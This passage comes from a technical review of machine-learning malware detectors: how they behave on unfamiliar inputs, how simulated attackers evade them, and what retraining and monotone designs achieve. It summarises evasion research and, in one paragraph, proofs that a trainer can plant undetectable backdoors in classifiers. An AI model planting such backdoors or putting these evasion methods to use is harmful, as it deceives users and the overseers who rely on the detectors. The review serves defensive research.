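They then looked inside networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The features of inputs further from the training data overlapped less with the directions that the next layer's weights amplify, so the signal weakened from layer to layer. When they set the signal at a late layer of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. The signal also weakened in networks with batch or layer normalisation.

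Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involved adversarial MNIST digits, altered to increase the network's loss. By the researchers' measure, these were stranger than ordinary digits, but they produced larger internal features and predictions further from the constant. The second was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding isolated noisy pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

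Later work gives mixed support for the shrinking mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports it with a network trained on CIFAR-10 that had only two features before its final layer. The network placed images of house numbers near the origin of that two-dimensional space. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, find that smaller features for unfamiliar images are not a general rule. In some widely used image models, feature size varies greatly between and within the familiar classes. They attribute earlier reports of the rule mostly to simple networks and very long training.

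### Why both results can hold

Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of inputs that stayed within a fixed range. One network can show both effects. Suppose a ReLU detector's malicious score exceeds its benign score by s − 2.94, where s is the signal from the input and −2.94 is the final bias. With no signal, the malicious score is 0.05 after the softmax. A strange file with s = 0.8 gets 0.10, which is close to that constant. If the earlier layers have no biases, multiplying every feature of the file by 10 also multiplies s by 10. The gap is then 5.06 and the score 0.994. (The numbers are invented.)

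Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results similarly, pointing to normalisation layers and to high-dimensional inputs that leave little more than the bias. They add that softmax outputs are bounded and cannot diverge, but this does not resolve the conflict, because a confidence of 1 is within the bounds. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that dimension matters because most pairs of training inputs in a very high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the conditions under which they prove unlimited growth rarely occur.

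A fixed range does not guarantee low confidence, however. When Hein and colleagues projected their scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values, the ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images a confidence above 95 percent on all four datasets tested. Even without scaling, the drift toward the constant can be slight. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 confidence on ordinary test images and 0.83 on noise. Complete reversion to the constant would have given about 0.10, since the ten classes are equally common.

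Malware features such as file sizes and counts have no fixed upper limit, unlike byte frequencies written as fractions, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose developers rescale file size by subtracting a mean of 2 megabytes and dividing by a standard deviation of 5 megabytes. A 150-megabyte installer then has a value of 29.6, and a ReLU network without normalisation may extrapolate linearly far beyond its training data. Capping the value at 3 would prevent this, but the detector could then no longer use size to tell very large files apart.

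### What the label mix implies for a detector

Suppose 95 percent of a detector's training data are benign. If the detector gave every input the same malicious score q, its average log loss would be −0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.05, where it is 0.20, and it rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5. If the drift that Kang and colleagues describe also occurs in this detector, inputs very far from the training data will get scores near 0.05 and pass at a threshold of 0.5. This is an inference, since their experiments did not include malware or malicious prompts.

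The same reasoning gives different defaults for other label mixes and thresholds.

| Malicious share of training data | Score after complete drift | Label at threshold 0.5 | Label at threshold 0.871 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 | Benign | Benign |
| 50% | 0.50 | On the threshold | Benign |
| 80% | 0.80 | Malicious | Benign |
| 95% | 0.95 | Malicious | Malicious |

A high threshold would therefore let strange inputs pass even if the training data were balanced. Weighting the classes also changes the default. If each malicious example counts 19 times as much as a benign one, a dataset with 5 percent malicious examples has the same constant solution as a balanced one.

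The overall label mix may also be a poor guide to the default score. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analyse mathematically, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If half of those examples are malicious, the bias is zero and the default score is 0.5, even if 95 percent of the whole dataset is benign.

Evidence from image classifiers trained on classes of unequal size is ambiguous. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) examines such classifiers combined with a test for unfamiliar images. Predictions tended to follow the class sizes in the training data when the test misclassified unfamiliar images as familiar, but were nearly even across classes when it correctly flagged them as unfamiliar. With one method, each of the ten classes got an average probability between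 0.11 and 0.16. That seems to contradict the inference that predictions on unfamiliar images follow class sizes, but this method trains the network to give even predictions on such images, so the result does not show what ordinary training would do.

For detectors built from language models, the most relevant experiments are in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained language model, to judge whether answers to questions were correct. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers and half had incorrect ones. The model increasingly judged answers to unfamiliar questions to be correct when all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers, and incorrect when they all had incorrect answers. Its default judgment followed the labels of the unfamiliar training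 examples rather than the overall mix of labels.

If this carries over to prompt detectors, a detector whose training set is 95 percent benign could still label unfamiliar prompts "malicious" by default, provided that nearly all the unusual prompts in that set are attacks. However, the test questions had the same format as the training questions and were unfamiliar only in the knowledge they required. The default may be different for prompts in an unusual format or encoding.

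## How does an attacker exploit unconstrained regions?

Training selects a detector that makes few errors on inputs drawn from p(x, y), but an attacker can change a malicious program's features until the detector labels it benign. The modified program may have a combination of features whose probability under p is close to zero. Training gave that combination almost no weight, but the attacker can use it in every program they send.

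In symbols, an attack is a function a that replaces the features x of a malicious input with a(x) and leaves benign inputs alone. The expected error after the attack is

E_a(f) = the average of ℓ(y, f(a(x))) over (x, y) drawn from p,

where ℓ is the zero-one loss. The true label y stays the same because the program is still harmful. A low E(f) does not imply a low E_a(f). On the line, the interval rule made no errors until all malicious inputs moved to 10, and then it missed every one of them.

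The attacker's choice has limits, because the changed program must still run and do its harm. Many researchers therefore let a simulated attacker add content but not remove any, so that feature counts can only rise. They also set a budget k for the total number of additions. With x′ for the changed features, the attacker's problem is

minimise g(x′) subject to x′ ≥ x and Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ k.

Research on images usually allows the attacker only small changes, since a person would notice a large one. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that this reasoning fails for malware. The victim never looks at the bytes, so the attacker can make large changes as long as the program still works. Such changes can take a file far from all training data.

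### Blind-spot evasion and mimicry

A changed file can escape detection because it resembles nothing in the training data and the detector happens to label that region of feature space benign, which is called blind-spot evasion. In mimicry, the file escapes because its features match those of benign files.

Blind spots and mimicry can both occur in the toy table of signatures and packing. Of every 1,000 programs, 78 are malicious, unsigned and packed, and the Bayes-optimal classifier flags them all. Suppose these 78 programs reappear, still packed but with an ordinary signature. No program in the original distribution has those features, so the classifier can label them either way. If it labels them benign, all 78 pass through a blind spot. If the 78 programs instead reappear unpacked and with an ordinary signature, they have the same features as 620 benign programs and pass by mimicry.

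In either case, the detector misses 78 more programs, and its expected error rises from 13.0 to 20.8 percent. Developers cannot tell from the error rate alone which kind of evasion took place, but the remedies differ. They can retrain the detector to flag signed packed programs without blocking any benign ones, but to catch the mimics, it would also have to flag the 620 benign programs.

### Feature vulnerability and learning vulnerability

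Maiorca and colleagues turn this distinction into a formula. Let f* be a Bayes-optimal classifier for the original distribution, and f′ one for the attacked data. The attack raises the error of f* by E_a(f*) − E(f*). Adding and subtracting E_a(f′) splits this rise into two parts:

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)].

The feature vulnerability, E_a(f′) − E(f*), is the rise in the error that no classifier using these features can avoid. The learning vulnerability, E_a(f*) − E_a(f′), is the additional error that retraining on attacked data could remove.

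Suppose f* has an error of 0.02 before the attack and 0.45 after it, and the best classifier on the attacked data has an error of 0.12. The feature vulnerability is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 and the learning vulnerability is 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33, which add up to the total rise of 0.43. Retraining can reduce the error to 0.12 at best. To reduce it further, the developers need features that still differ between attacked and benign files.

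The two attacks on the toy table split as follows.

| | Blind-spot evasion | Mimicry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of f* before the attack | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Error of f* after the attack | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Lowest possible error after the attack | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| Feature vulnerability (percentage points) | −0.9 | 6.9 |
| Learning vulnerability (percentage points) | 8.7 | 0.9 |

Feature vulnerability is negative for the blind-spot attack because the attack makes the classes easier to separate. It moves the 78 malicious programs out of the unsigned packed group, leaving only the nine benign ones. f′ can then stop flagging those nine, and it catches all 78 malicious programs in their new group.

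The learning vulnerability depends on which of the optimal classifiers the developers have. If f* had labelled signed packed programs malicious, the blind-spot attack would not have raised its error. The mimicry figures would stay the same, because every optimal classifier for the original table labels ordinary unpacked programs benign.

The formula also treats the attack as fixed, but a real attacker can respond to f′ once developers deploy it. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) accounts for this by comparing the lowest ordinary error with the lowest error any classifier can reach against an attacker who responds to that classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives formulas for the lowest error under attack as a function of the attacker's budget.

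In a simple case, benign inputs lie on a line between 0 and 1, malicious ones lie between 2 and 3, and the attacker can move any malicious input by up to b. If b is below 1, a cut-off at 1 still catches every malicious input. If b is between 1 and 2, no classifier can get its error below (b − 1)/2. For b = 1.2, this minimum is 10 percent. A cut-off at 1 reaches it by missing the malicious inputs that started below 2.2, and a cut-off at 0.8 reaches it by flagging the benign inputs above 0.8. When nobody attacks, the cut-off at 1 makes no errors, but the cut-off at 0.8 still has an error of 10 percent. Frank gives further examples of classifiers that are equally good under attack but have different ordinary error rates, so developers may be able to gain accuracy by choosing carefully among them.

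### Blind spots that do not help the attacker

A detector can also label a blind spot malicious, in which case moving a file there does not help the attacker. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in 2013 when they simulated attacks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The search can end in a region where p(x) is close to zero and the score is flat, and a file there may or may not evade detection.

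One of their targets was a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel. A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the classes, and this kernel lets the boundary curve. Its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training files, plus a constant:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one, and a positive score means "malicious". As in a radial-basis network, the similarities fade to zero far from the training files, so the sign of b determines the label for the whole distant region. If b is positive, files there are labelled malicious, and the score is too flat to guide the search out of the region.

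Biggio and colleagues therefore added a density term that rewards closeness to benign files. The attacker minimises

g(x′) − (λ/n) Σ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n known benign files. The function k is 1 when x′ coincides with a benign file and fades towards 0 with distance, at a rate that h controls. In their experiments with PDF documents, h was 10, so a benign file at a distance of 10 changes contributed 0.37 and one at a distance of 50 changes contributed 0.007. The number λ sets how much closeness counts relative to a low score. With λ = 0, the attacker follows the score alone and may end up anywhere. A large λ steers the attack towards mimicry.

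Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. Without the density term, the altered image only faintly resembled a 7, but the classifier still accepted it as one. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and the classifier's score fell more slowly.

They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF documents, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files. The detectors used about 100 keyword counts as features and had a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The simulated attacker could only increase the counts. Without the density term, 5 to 10 changes were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. Radial-basis SVMs were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust. Adding the density term made the attack less successful against the linear SVM, because it took a less direct path, but more successful against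 the radial-basis SVMs and the neural networks.

The neural networks appeared robust partly because the search failed. Their output g was a sigmoid, whose slope is proportional to g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at g = 0.9999, so for many malicious files the search had almost no slope to follow at the start. A low success rate for one attack method does not rule out evasive inputs.

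In a variant of the experiment, the attackers had no copy of the detector. They instead trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had, using the real detector's labels. Attacks that targeted the substitute without the density term were only slightly less successful against the real detector. However, an attacker with a substitute knows least about the real detector's labels in regions without data, so Biggio and colleagues expect mimicry to be more reliable for such an attacker, though it requires more changes.

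### The Flash malware experiment

In 2017, Maiorca and colleagues studied whether retraining can repair such weaknesses. Adobe has since ended support for Flash, so the results now matter mainly for what they suggest about other detectors. The dataset had 6,635 Flash files, of which 2,209 were malicious. The researchers counted each file's structural elements and its uses of built-in functions, kept 50 of these counts as features, and capped each at 10.

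They trained a linear SVM, a radial-basis SVM and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They used half of the files for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. Without an attack, the random forest caught more than 98 percent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 2 percent. The radial-basis SVM performed similarly, and the linear one did poorly at false-positive rates below 2 percent.

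The simulated attacker knew the SVMs completely and could only increase the feature counts. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the SVMs caught none of the malware after 100 changes, while the random forest still caught about 40 percent. 100 changes is a lot, because the 50 features are each capped at 10 and the counts can total at most 500.

The random forest's result is not comparable with the others. A forest's score changes in jumps and has no gradient to follow, so Maiorca and colleagues attacked a radial-basis SVM trained on the same files and tested the resulting inputs on the forest. Some of these inputs may have failed to evade the forest only because the two models differ. The researchers decline to conclude that random forests are more secure.

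### Why retraining helped little

For each split, the researchers took 1,000 malicious training files, attacked each with 50, 100 and 150 changes, and added the 3,000 results to the roughly 3,300 original training files. They retrained the radial-basis SVM and the random forest on this larger set and repeated the attack, but detection improved only a little.

Maiorca and colleagues attribute this to the features. None of the 50 was much more common in malware than in benign files and also impossible to disguise, so an attacker could make malware look benign just by adding content. To measure how far this had gone, they used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which compares the density of benign inputs, p_b, with that of attacked malicious inputs, p_m:

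BC = ∫ √(p_b(x) p_m(x)) dx.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 0 if the two distributions have no overlap and 1 if they are identical. When both classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is at most BC/2. The researchers reported how much the attack raised BC/2.

| Number of changes | Attack on the original SVM | New attack on the retrained SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
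| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

The attacked files moved closer to the benign ones as the budget grew, and closer still when the attack had to get past a retrained detector. This would be expected if retraining closes off the easiest escape regions and the next attack has to use other regions.

However, these numbers depend on the strong assumption that both classes are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. The coefficient then simplifies to e^(−D²/8σ²), where D is the distance between the average benign file and the average attacked file, so it reflects no difference between the classes except the one between their averages. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of the benign files, 10 in the other half, and 5 in every malicious file. Both averages are 5, so the formula gives complete overlap, although a decision tree with two cut-offs could separate the classes perfectly. Capped counts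 can easily have such uneven distributions.

The difference between the two values of BC/2 may also be far from the difference between the lowest possible errors, because each value is only an upper bound on the corresponding error.

Even taken at face value, the overlap accounts for only part of the failure. If both classes are equally common, a fall in detection from 98 percent to zero raises the error by 49 percentage points, but BC/2 rose by at most 13 points. Most of the damage would then come from learning vulnerability, which a better detector could in principle avoid. In the same study, adding the attacked files to the training set barely reduced performance on ordinary files, which Maiorca and colleagues take to mean that the attacked files were still considerably different from benign ones. The second attack may therefore have succeeded partly by finding blind spots that the 3,000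 added files did not cover.

Retraining on simulated attacks did help detect new malware that nobody had designed to evade this detector. The researchers trained on malware from before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. Retraining raised the radial-basis SVM's detection rate from 69.5 to 85.1 percent and the random forest's from 65.7 to 75 percent. The researchers suggest that small simulated changes resemble the differences between successive versions of real malware.

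### What later research changed

Missing data is not the only cause of evasion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces many adversarial examples to features that predict the label well on new data but that a small change to the input can reverse. A detector that relies on such a feature has learned something true about p. In the toy table, an ordinary signature is good evidence that a program is benign until attackers obtain signatures too.

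Maiorca and colleagues mostly changed feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent files, and built only a few real files by hand. Later studies also tested attacks on working files. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that detectors retrained on simulated changes to feature vectors did not become highly robust to attacks on real files. Retraining on one kind of real-file attack sometimes helped against another kind, but not for every detector.

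Gimenez and colleagues got better results from retraining. They ran eight kinds of attack on Windows malware and counted a file as safe if none succeeded within 60 seconds. With the standard EMBER features, tree-based detectors resisted the attacks on 73.5 to 81 percent of the files. After retraining with 1,033 attacked examples, they resisted about 95 percent, with no loss of ordinary performance. However, the attackers could observe only the detectors' outputs, so they were weaker than the fully informed attacker in the Flash experiment.

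The choice of features made an even larger difference. A nearest-neighbour detector, which labels a file according to the most similar training files, resisted none of the attacks when it used EMBER features. It resisted 93.5 percent when it used 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues had chosen because attackers cannot easily reduce them. This supports the claim by Maiorca and colleagues that features matter, although better features can remove blind spots as well as reduce overlap.

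Gimenez and colleagues also prove that a monotone detector, one whose score never falls when features rise, is completely safe from changes that never lower a feature. No sequence of such changes can turn "malicious" into "benign". Conversely, they prove that any detector robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. Monotonicity determines many labels in blind spots, because every point an attacker can reach from a flagged file by raising features must also be labeled "malicious".

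The guarantee can reduce detection, because a monotone detector cannot treat the presence of a feature as evidence that a file is benign. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), this constraint lowered an earlier malware classifier's detection rate over time by 13 percent.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps. They simulated attackers who could only add benign features. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector evaded non-monotone detectors about 96 percent of the time on average, but never evaded monotone ones. Many non-monotone detectors add up the evidence from all features, so enough benign features can outweigh the malicious ones. The resulting app combines malicious features with an unusual number of benign ones, so the detector can miss it even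 though it doesn't match any real benign app.

The best non-monotone detector tested had an F1 score of 48.1 without attacks, and its monotone counterpart had 38.4. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged apps that are malicious.) When the simulated attacker modified all malware and the detectors learned from it every month, the non-monotone detector's score fell to 36.7, while the monotone detector's stayed at 38.4. The constraint therefore improved the score only under attack, and it offers no guarantee against attackers who can remove or disguise malicious features.

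Herzog and colleagues also measure feature vulnerability more directly than with the Gaussian overlap, by counting the malicious apps whose features all appear in a single benign app. Adding the missing features to such a malicious app would make it identical to the benign one in feature space. No monotone detector can flag such an app without also flagging the benign one. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32 percent of the malware could be disguised this way. The share fell to 14 percent with 100,000 features and to 3 percent when the detector used every text string that the feature extractor produced. However, non-monotone detectors with the richest features were still easy to evade.

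The effect of monthly retraining on attacked apps varied widely between detectors. The fully informed attacker still evaded the original Drebin classifier every time, but its success rate against a newer detector trained by reinforcement learning fell from 100 to 26 percent. *REPLICANT* (2026) concludes that neither retraining on attacks nor having analysts regularly label new files is enough on its own, and that developers need to alternate the two.

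### When the trainer is the attacker

Someone who trains a model for others can directly choose its labels in regions without data. If such a region has a probability of 10⁻¹², relabelling it barely changes the expected error, and a test on a million inputs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including one from it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a trainer who keeps a secret key, called a backdoor, for changing the label of any input by altering it slightly. They note that the altered inputs must be vanishingly rare in the data distribution, or ordinary tests would reveal the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find a single input whose label has changed. For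 two particular training methods, even someone who inspects all the weights cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some further restrictions. Even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and the two differ only slightly in accuracy. With the key, the trainer can change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, which nobody can feasibly do without it.

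## How do malware detectors treat unfamiliar software?

Ordinary software can be unfamiliar enough to mislead a detector, even without an attacker. Jérémy Canale measured this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using the experiment mentioned earlier, which left benign programs made with Microsoft's build tools out of the training data.

### One toolchain left out

Canale collected 184,103 Windows files. The malware came from SOREL-20M, a public collection, with the oldest files in the training set and the newest in the test set. The benign files came from open-source software, and no package contributed files to both sets. A withheld set consisted of 3,634 files belonging to Python, .NET and PowerShell.

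Two of the detectors were MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and an ensemble of decision trees that uses EMBER features. Canale compared them by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

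With benign files from familiar toolchains, MalConv had an AUC of 0.999993, so it ranked about seven in a million pairs of malicious and benign files wrongly. It detected 99.92 percent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. With benign files from the withheld toolchain, its AUC fell to 0.958, or 42,000 wrong pairs in a million. The tree ensemble matched MalConv on familiar toolchains, and on the withheld one it kept an AUC of 0.9996 and a detection rate of 99.2 percent.

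MalConv's detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate was zero, despite an AUC of 0.958. It gave 18 percent of the withheld benign files a score above 0.999, so a threshold that flags only 1 percent of them, about 36 files, has to be so high that practically no malware exceeds it.

At its old threshold, MalConv would still have caught nearly all of the malware, so the unfamiliar toolchain first causes many false alarms. Detection collapses only if the developers raise the threshold to stop these alarms.

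### What the false alarms cost

In the security system that Canale studied, a detector scores every new file and sends suspicious ones to a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs a program and records what it does. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector MalConv missed 0.08 percent of the malware. It sent 0.09 percent of benign files from familiar toolchains to the sandbox, compared with 29.9 percent of benign files from the toolchain withheld from training.

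How useful those alarms are depends on how rare malware is. If a share π of new files is malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of escalated files that are malicious is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one new file in 1,000 is malicious and the detection rate stays at 99.92 percent.

| Per million new files | Familiar toolchains | Withheld toolchain |
| --- | --- | --- |
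| Malicious files escalated | 999 | 999 |
| Benign files escalated | 899 | 298,701 |
| Malicious share of escalated files | 53% | 0.33% |

About half of the files that reach the sandbox are malicious in the first case, compared with one in 300 in the second. A threshold of 0.999 would not fix this, because 18 percent of the benign files score even higher. Even if the detector still caught every malicious file, only 0.55 percent of the files reaching the sandbox would be malicious.

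The second column assumes that all new benign software comes from the unfamiliar toolchain. If only 1 percent of it does, the malicious share is about 20 percent, still well below 53 percent. That 1 percent of benign files would cause more than three quarters of the false alarms.

Canale also fed the detector's scores for real files into a simulation of a company with 200 employees. When 300 new benign programs arrived each working day, the detector alone raised 1.6 false alarms a day with familiar toolchains and 57 with the unfamiliar one. At 3,000 new programs a day, the figures were 5.3 and 539. A system that combined the scores with other evidence, and gave less weight to alarms that went off often, avoided most of the extra false alarms, but it also gave less weight to correct alarms. With the unfamiliar toolchain, this system caught 61 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs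 when 300 new benign programs arrived a day and 49 percent when 3,000 did.

### What the byte-level detector had learned

Canale concludes that MalConv had learned to recognise toolchains as much as harmfulness. The toolchain was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting link to harmfulness. Truncation was not the cause, because MalConv2, a related network that read whole files of up to 64 megabytes, did no better on the withheld toolchain. Its AUC was 0.947, and it escalated 31 percent of benign files from that toolchain at a threshold of 0.5.

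The ordinary test could not have exposed the shortcut, because almost any information about a file was enough to separate the two classes in this collection. A histogram of byte values, which ignores their order, reached an AUC of 0.990. Each group of EMBER features alone reached at least 0.998, and so did the first 4 kilobytes of each file.

MalConv's confidence suggests that the withheld files may have been close to training examples in its feature space. Criminals use Microsoft's compiler too, so the training set probably included many programs with the same traces, all of them malicious. This would explain scores above 0.999 better than the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. Somebody could test this conjecture by also removing malware built with Microsoft's tools from the training set.

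Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, looked for shortcuts inside individual files. They studied MalConv and BBDNN, a deeper network that reads the first 100 kilobytes, both trained on the EMBER dataset. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from an empty file to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each byte along the way. They calculated how much of this response came from different parts of the file. They were most interested in the DOS header, which Windows programs keep only for compatibility with an older system, and the slack bytes, unused space the compiler leaves between sections.

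| Detector | Files | Program code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | Benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

Code mattered most, but on benign files the slack bytes accounted for a quarter to two fifths of the response. This fits Canale's finding, since the compiler determines the slack. But the support is weak, because the study used only 210 malicious and 210 benign files, with all the benign ones from a single Windows 11 system folder, and Perasso and colleagues did not check whether changing the slack bytes changes the label. Such measurements can mislead when a file contains several clues that are each enough to classify it. In Canale's MalConv, a similar method attributed 86 percent of the response to the body of the file, yet the first 4 kilobytes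 were enough for near-perfect classification.

A plausible reason the tree ensemble handled the withheld files is that a different compiler changes a program's imported functions and sections much less than its bytes, so the files were still close to the benign training data in EMBER features. However, the two detectors also use different types of model, so the experiment does not prove that the features alone made the difference.

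Structural features can be shortcuts too. On macOS, a universal binary contains versions of a program for two types of processor. In Canale's training period, 65 percent of the Mac malware was universal, but none of the benign packages were. A detector that used only header features reached a validation AUC of 0.999. In the two newest weeks of data, only 17 percent of the malware was universal, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Byte histograms, a cruder description of a file, still reached 0.978. Neither kind of feature is safer in general, because a detector's performance depends on whether the difference it relies on persists when the software changes.

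### Does leaving out a toolchain resemble ordinary change?

The 29.9 percent is not an estimate for a commercial product, because no security company would deliberately train a Windows detector without benign files from Microsoft's compiler. A company's data could still lack files from a less common toolchain, or from one that did not exist when the data was collected. The 3,634 files come from a few related pieces of software, so they are much less informative than 3,634 independent programs.

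Experiments with a newer kind of software suggest that the problem extends beyond this choice of toolchain. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tests detectors of malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. One detector, a support vector machine that used words as features, flagged 11 of 97 benign skills from one source when its training set included other skills from that source. When the researchers withheld the whole source from training, it flagged 293 of 455, or 64 percent. For a second source, the rate rose from zero to 52 percent. The detector still caught 96 percent of the malicious skills in the withheld sources, so here too the loss of accuracy came almost entirely from false alarms.

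*SkillScreen* (2026) reports similar results for a different detector. Thresholds that flagged 8 to 11 percent of benign skills during development flagged 56 to 64 percent of those from unseen sources. Of the 169 benign skills used to choose the thresholds, 165 came from one source. In another test, where the benign training and test data came from the same sources, the share flagged in testing matched the share flagged during development. *SkillScreen* therefore recommends collecting benign training data from more sources. This should help with sources that developers can find, but the data cannot include software that has not been written yet.

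Most change is more gradual. To measure it, Canale used BODMAS, a dataset of features from 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files. It covers August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained a tree ensemble on the first three months, with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and used it to label the files from the next eleven.

| Month | AUC | Actual false-positive rate | Share of malware from new families | Detection rate, new families | Detection rate, all malware |
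| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 1.3% | 70% | 97.8% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 1.8% | 78% | 98.5% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 2.3% | 75% | 98.6% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 11.9% | 96% | 97.6% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 18.1% | 94% | 96.2% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 11.7% | 89% | 96.2% |

The AUC never fell below 0.9986, but in February the detector flagged six times as many benign files as its developers would have planned for. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, this increase lowers the malicious share of flagged files from about 50 to 14 percent. The AUC hardly reflects such changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by 0.05, the AUC would stay the same, but more benign files would cross a fixed threshold. Canale therefore advises security teams to monitor how often the detector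 raises an alarm as well as how well it ranks files.

The detector caught 97 to 99 percent of malware from known families but missed new families more often. New families made up a small share of the malware at first, so even a 70 percent detection rate for them barely affected the overall rate. By July they were 18 percent of the malware and about 29 percent of the misses.

Monthly retraining helped, though unevenly. In the last two months it raised the detection rate from 96.2 to 99.5 percent. In January the false-positive rate was 0.34 percent even with retraining. In February retraining brought it down to 0.03 percent, but the detection rate fell from 98.6 to 95.9 percent.

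MalConv was also stable against newer malware. Over four months of SOREL-20M files, its detection rate stayed above 99.8 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. But the same network failed when the benign software came from a new toolchain. Testing only on newer files can miss this weakness if the newer benign files come from the same sources as the older ones.

### From the sandbox to the user's computer

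Behavioural detectors classify a program by its trace, a record of actions such as creating files and starting other programs. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on traces from sandboxes. A detector that protects a user's computer has to classify traces from that computer, which antivirus companies call an endpoint.

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, compared program traces from customers' computers with traces from sandboxes. An antivirus company had recorded about a million traces from roughly 26,000 Windows programs, about 900 of them malicious, on customers' computers in over 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The researchers gathered traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained detectors on programs that first appeared before April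 2018 and tested them on later ones.

| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | About 17% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | About 49% |

The 17 percent is optimistic because Kaya and colleagues chose models by their results on the endpoint test data, which developers who have only sandbox traces cannot do. When the researchers chose models by their results in the training sandbox, the same type of detector caught 95 percent of malware in that sandbox, 61 percent in the other sandbox and 11 percent on endpoints.

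Some of the drop came from programs that were harder to classify, rather than from unfamiliar behaviour. The company had recorded only programs that its earlier checks could not classify. When the researchers gave the sandbox test set the same mix of malware families as the endpoint set, detection in the sandbox fell from 93 to 63 percent, so the mix accounts for about 30 of the 77 percentage points between the sandbox and endpoint results. The benign endpoint programs were also harder. Nearly 8 percent of them were updates to Windows Defender, which make sensitive changes to the system and can look malicious. The sandbox test set had only two such files.

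The rest of the gap is largely due to differences in the traces. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 shortcuts that came from how the sandboxes were set up. One sandbox had a Chinese web browser installed, and some malware attaches its code to any program it finds. The browser therefore appeared in the traces of 9 percent of the programs in that sandbox's training data, all of them malicious. On endpoints, it appeared in the traces of 0.2 percent of the programs, none of them malicious. Spotify was a similar shortcut in the other sandbox.

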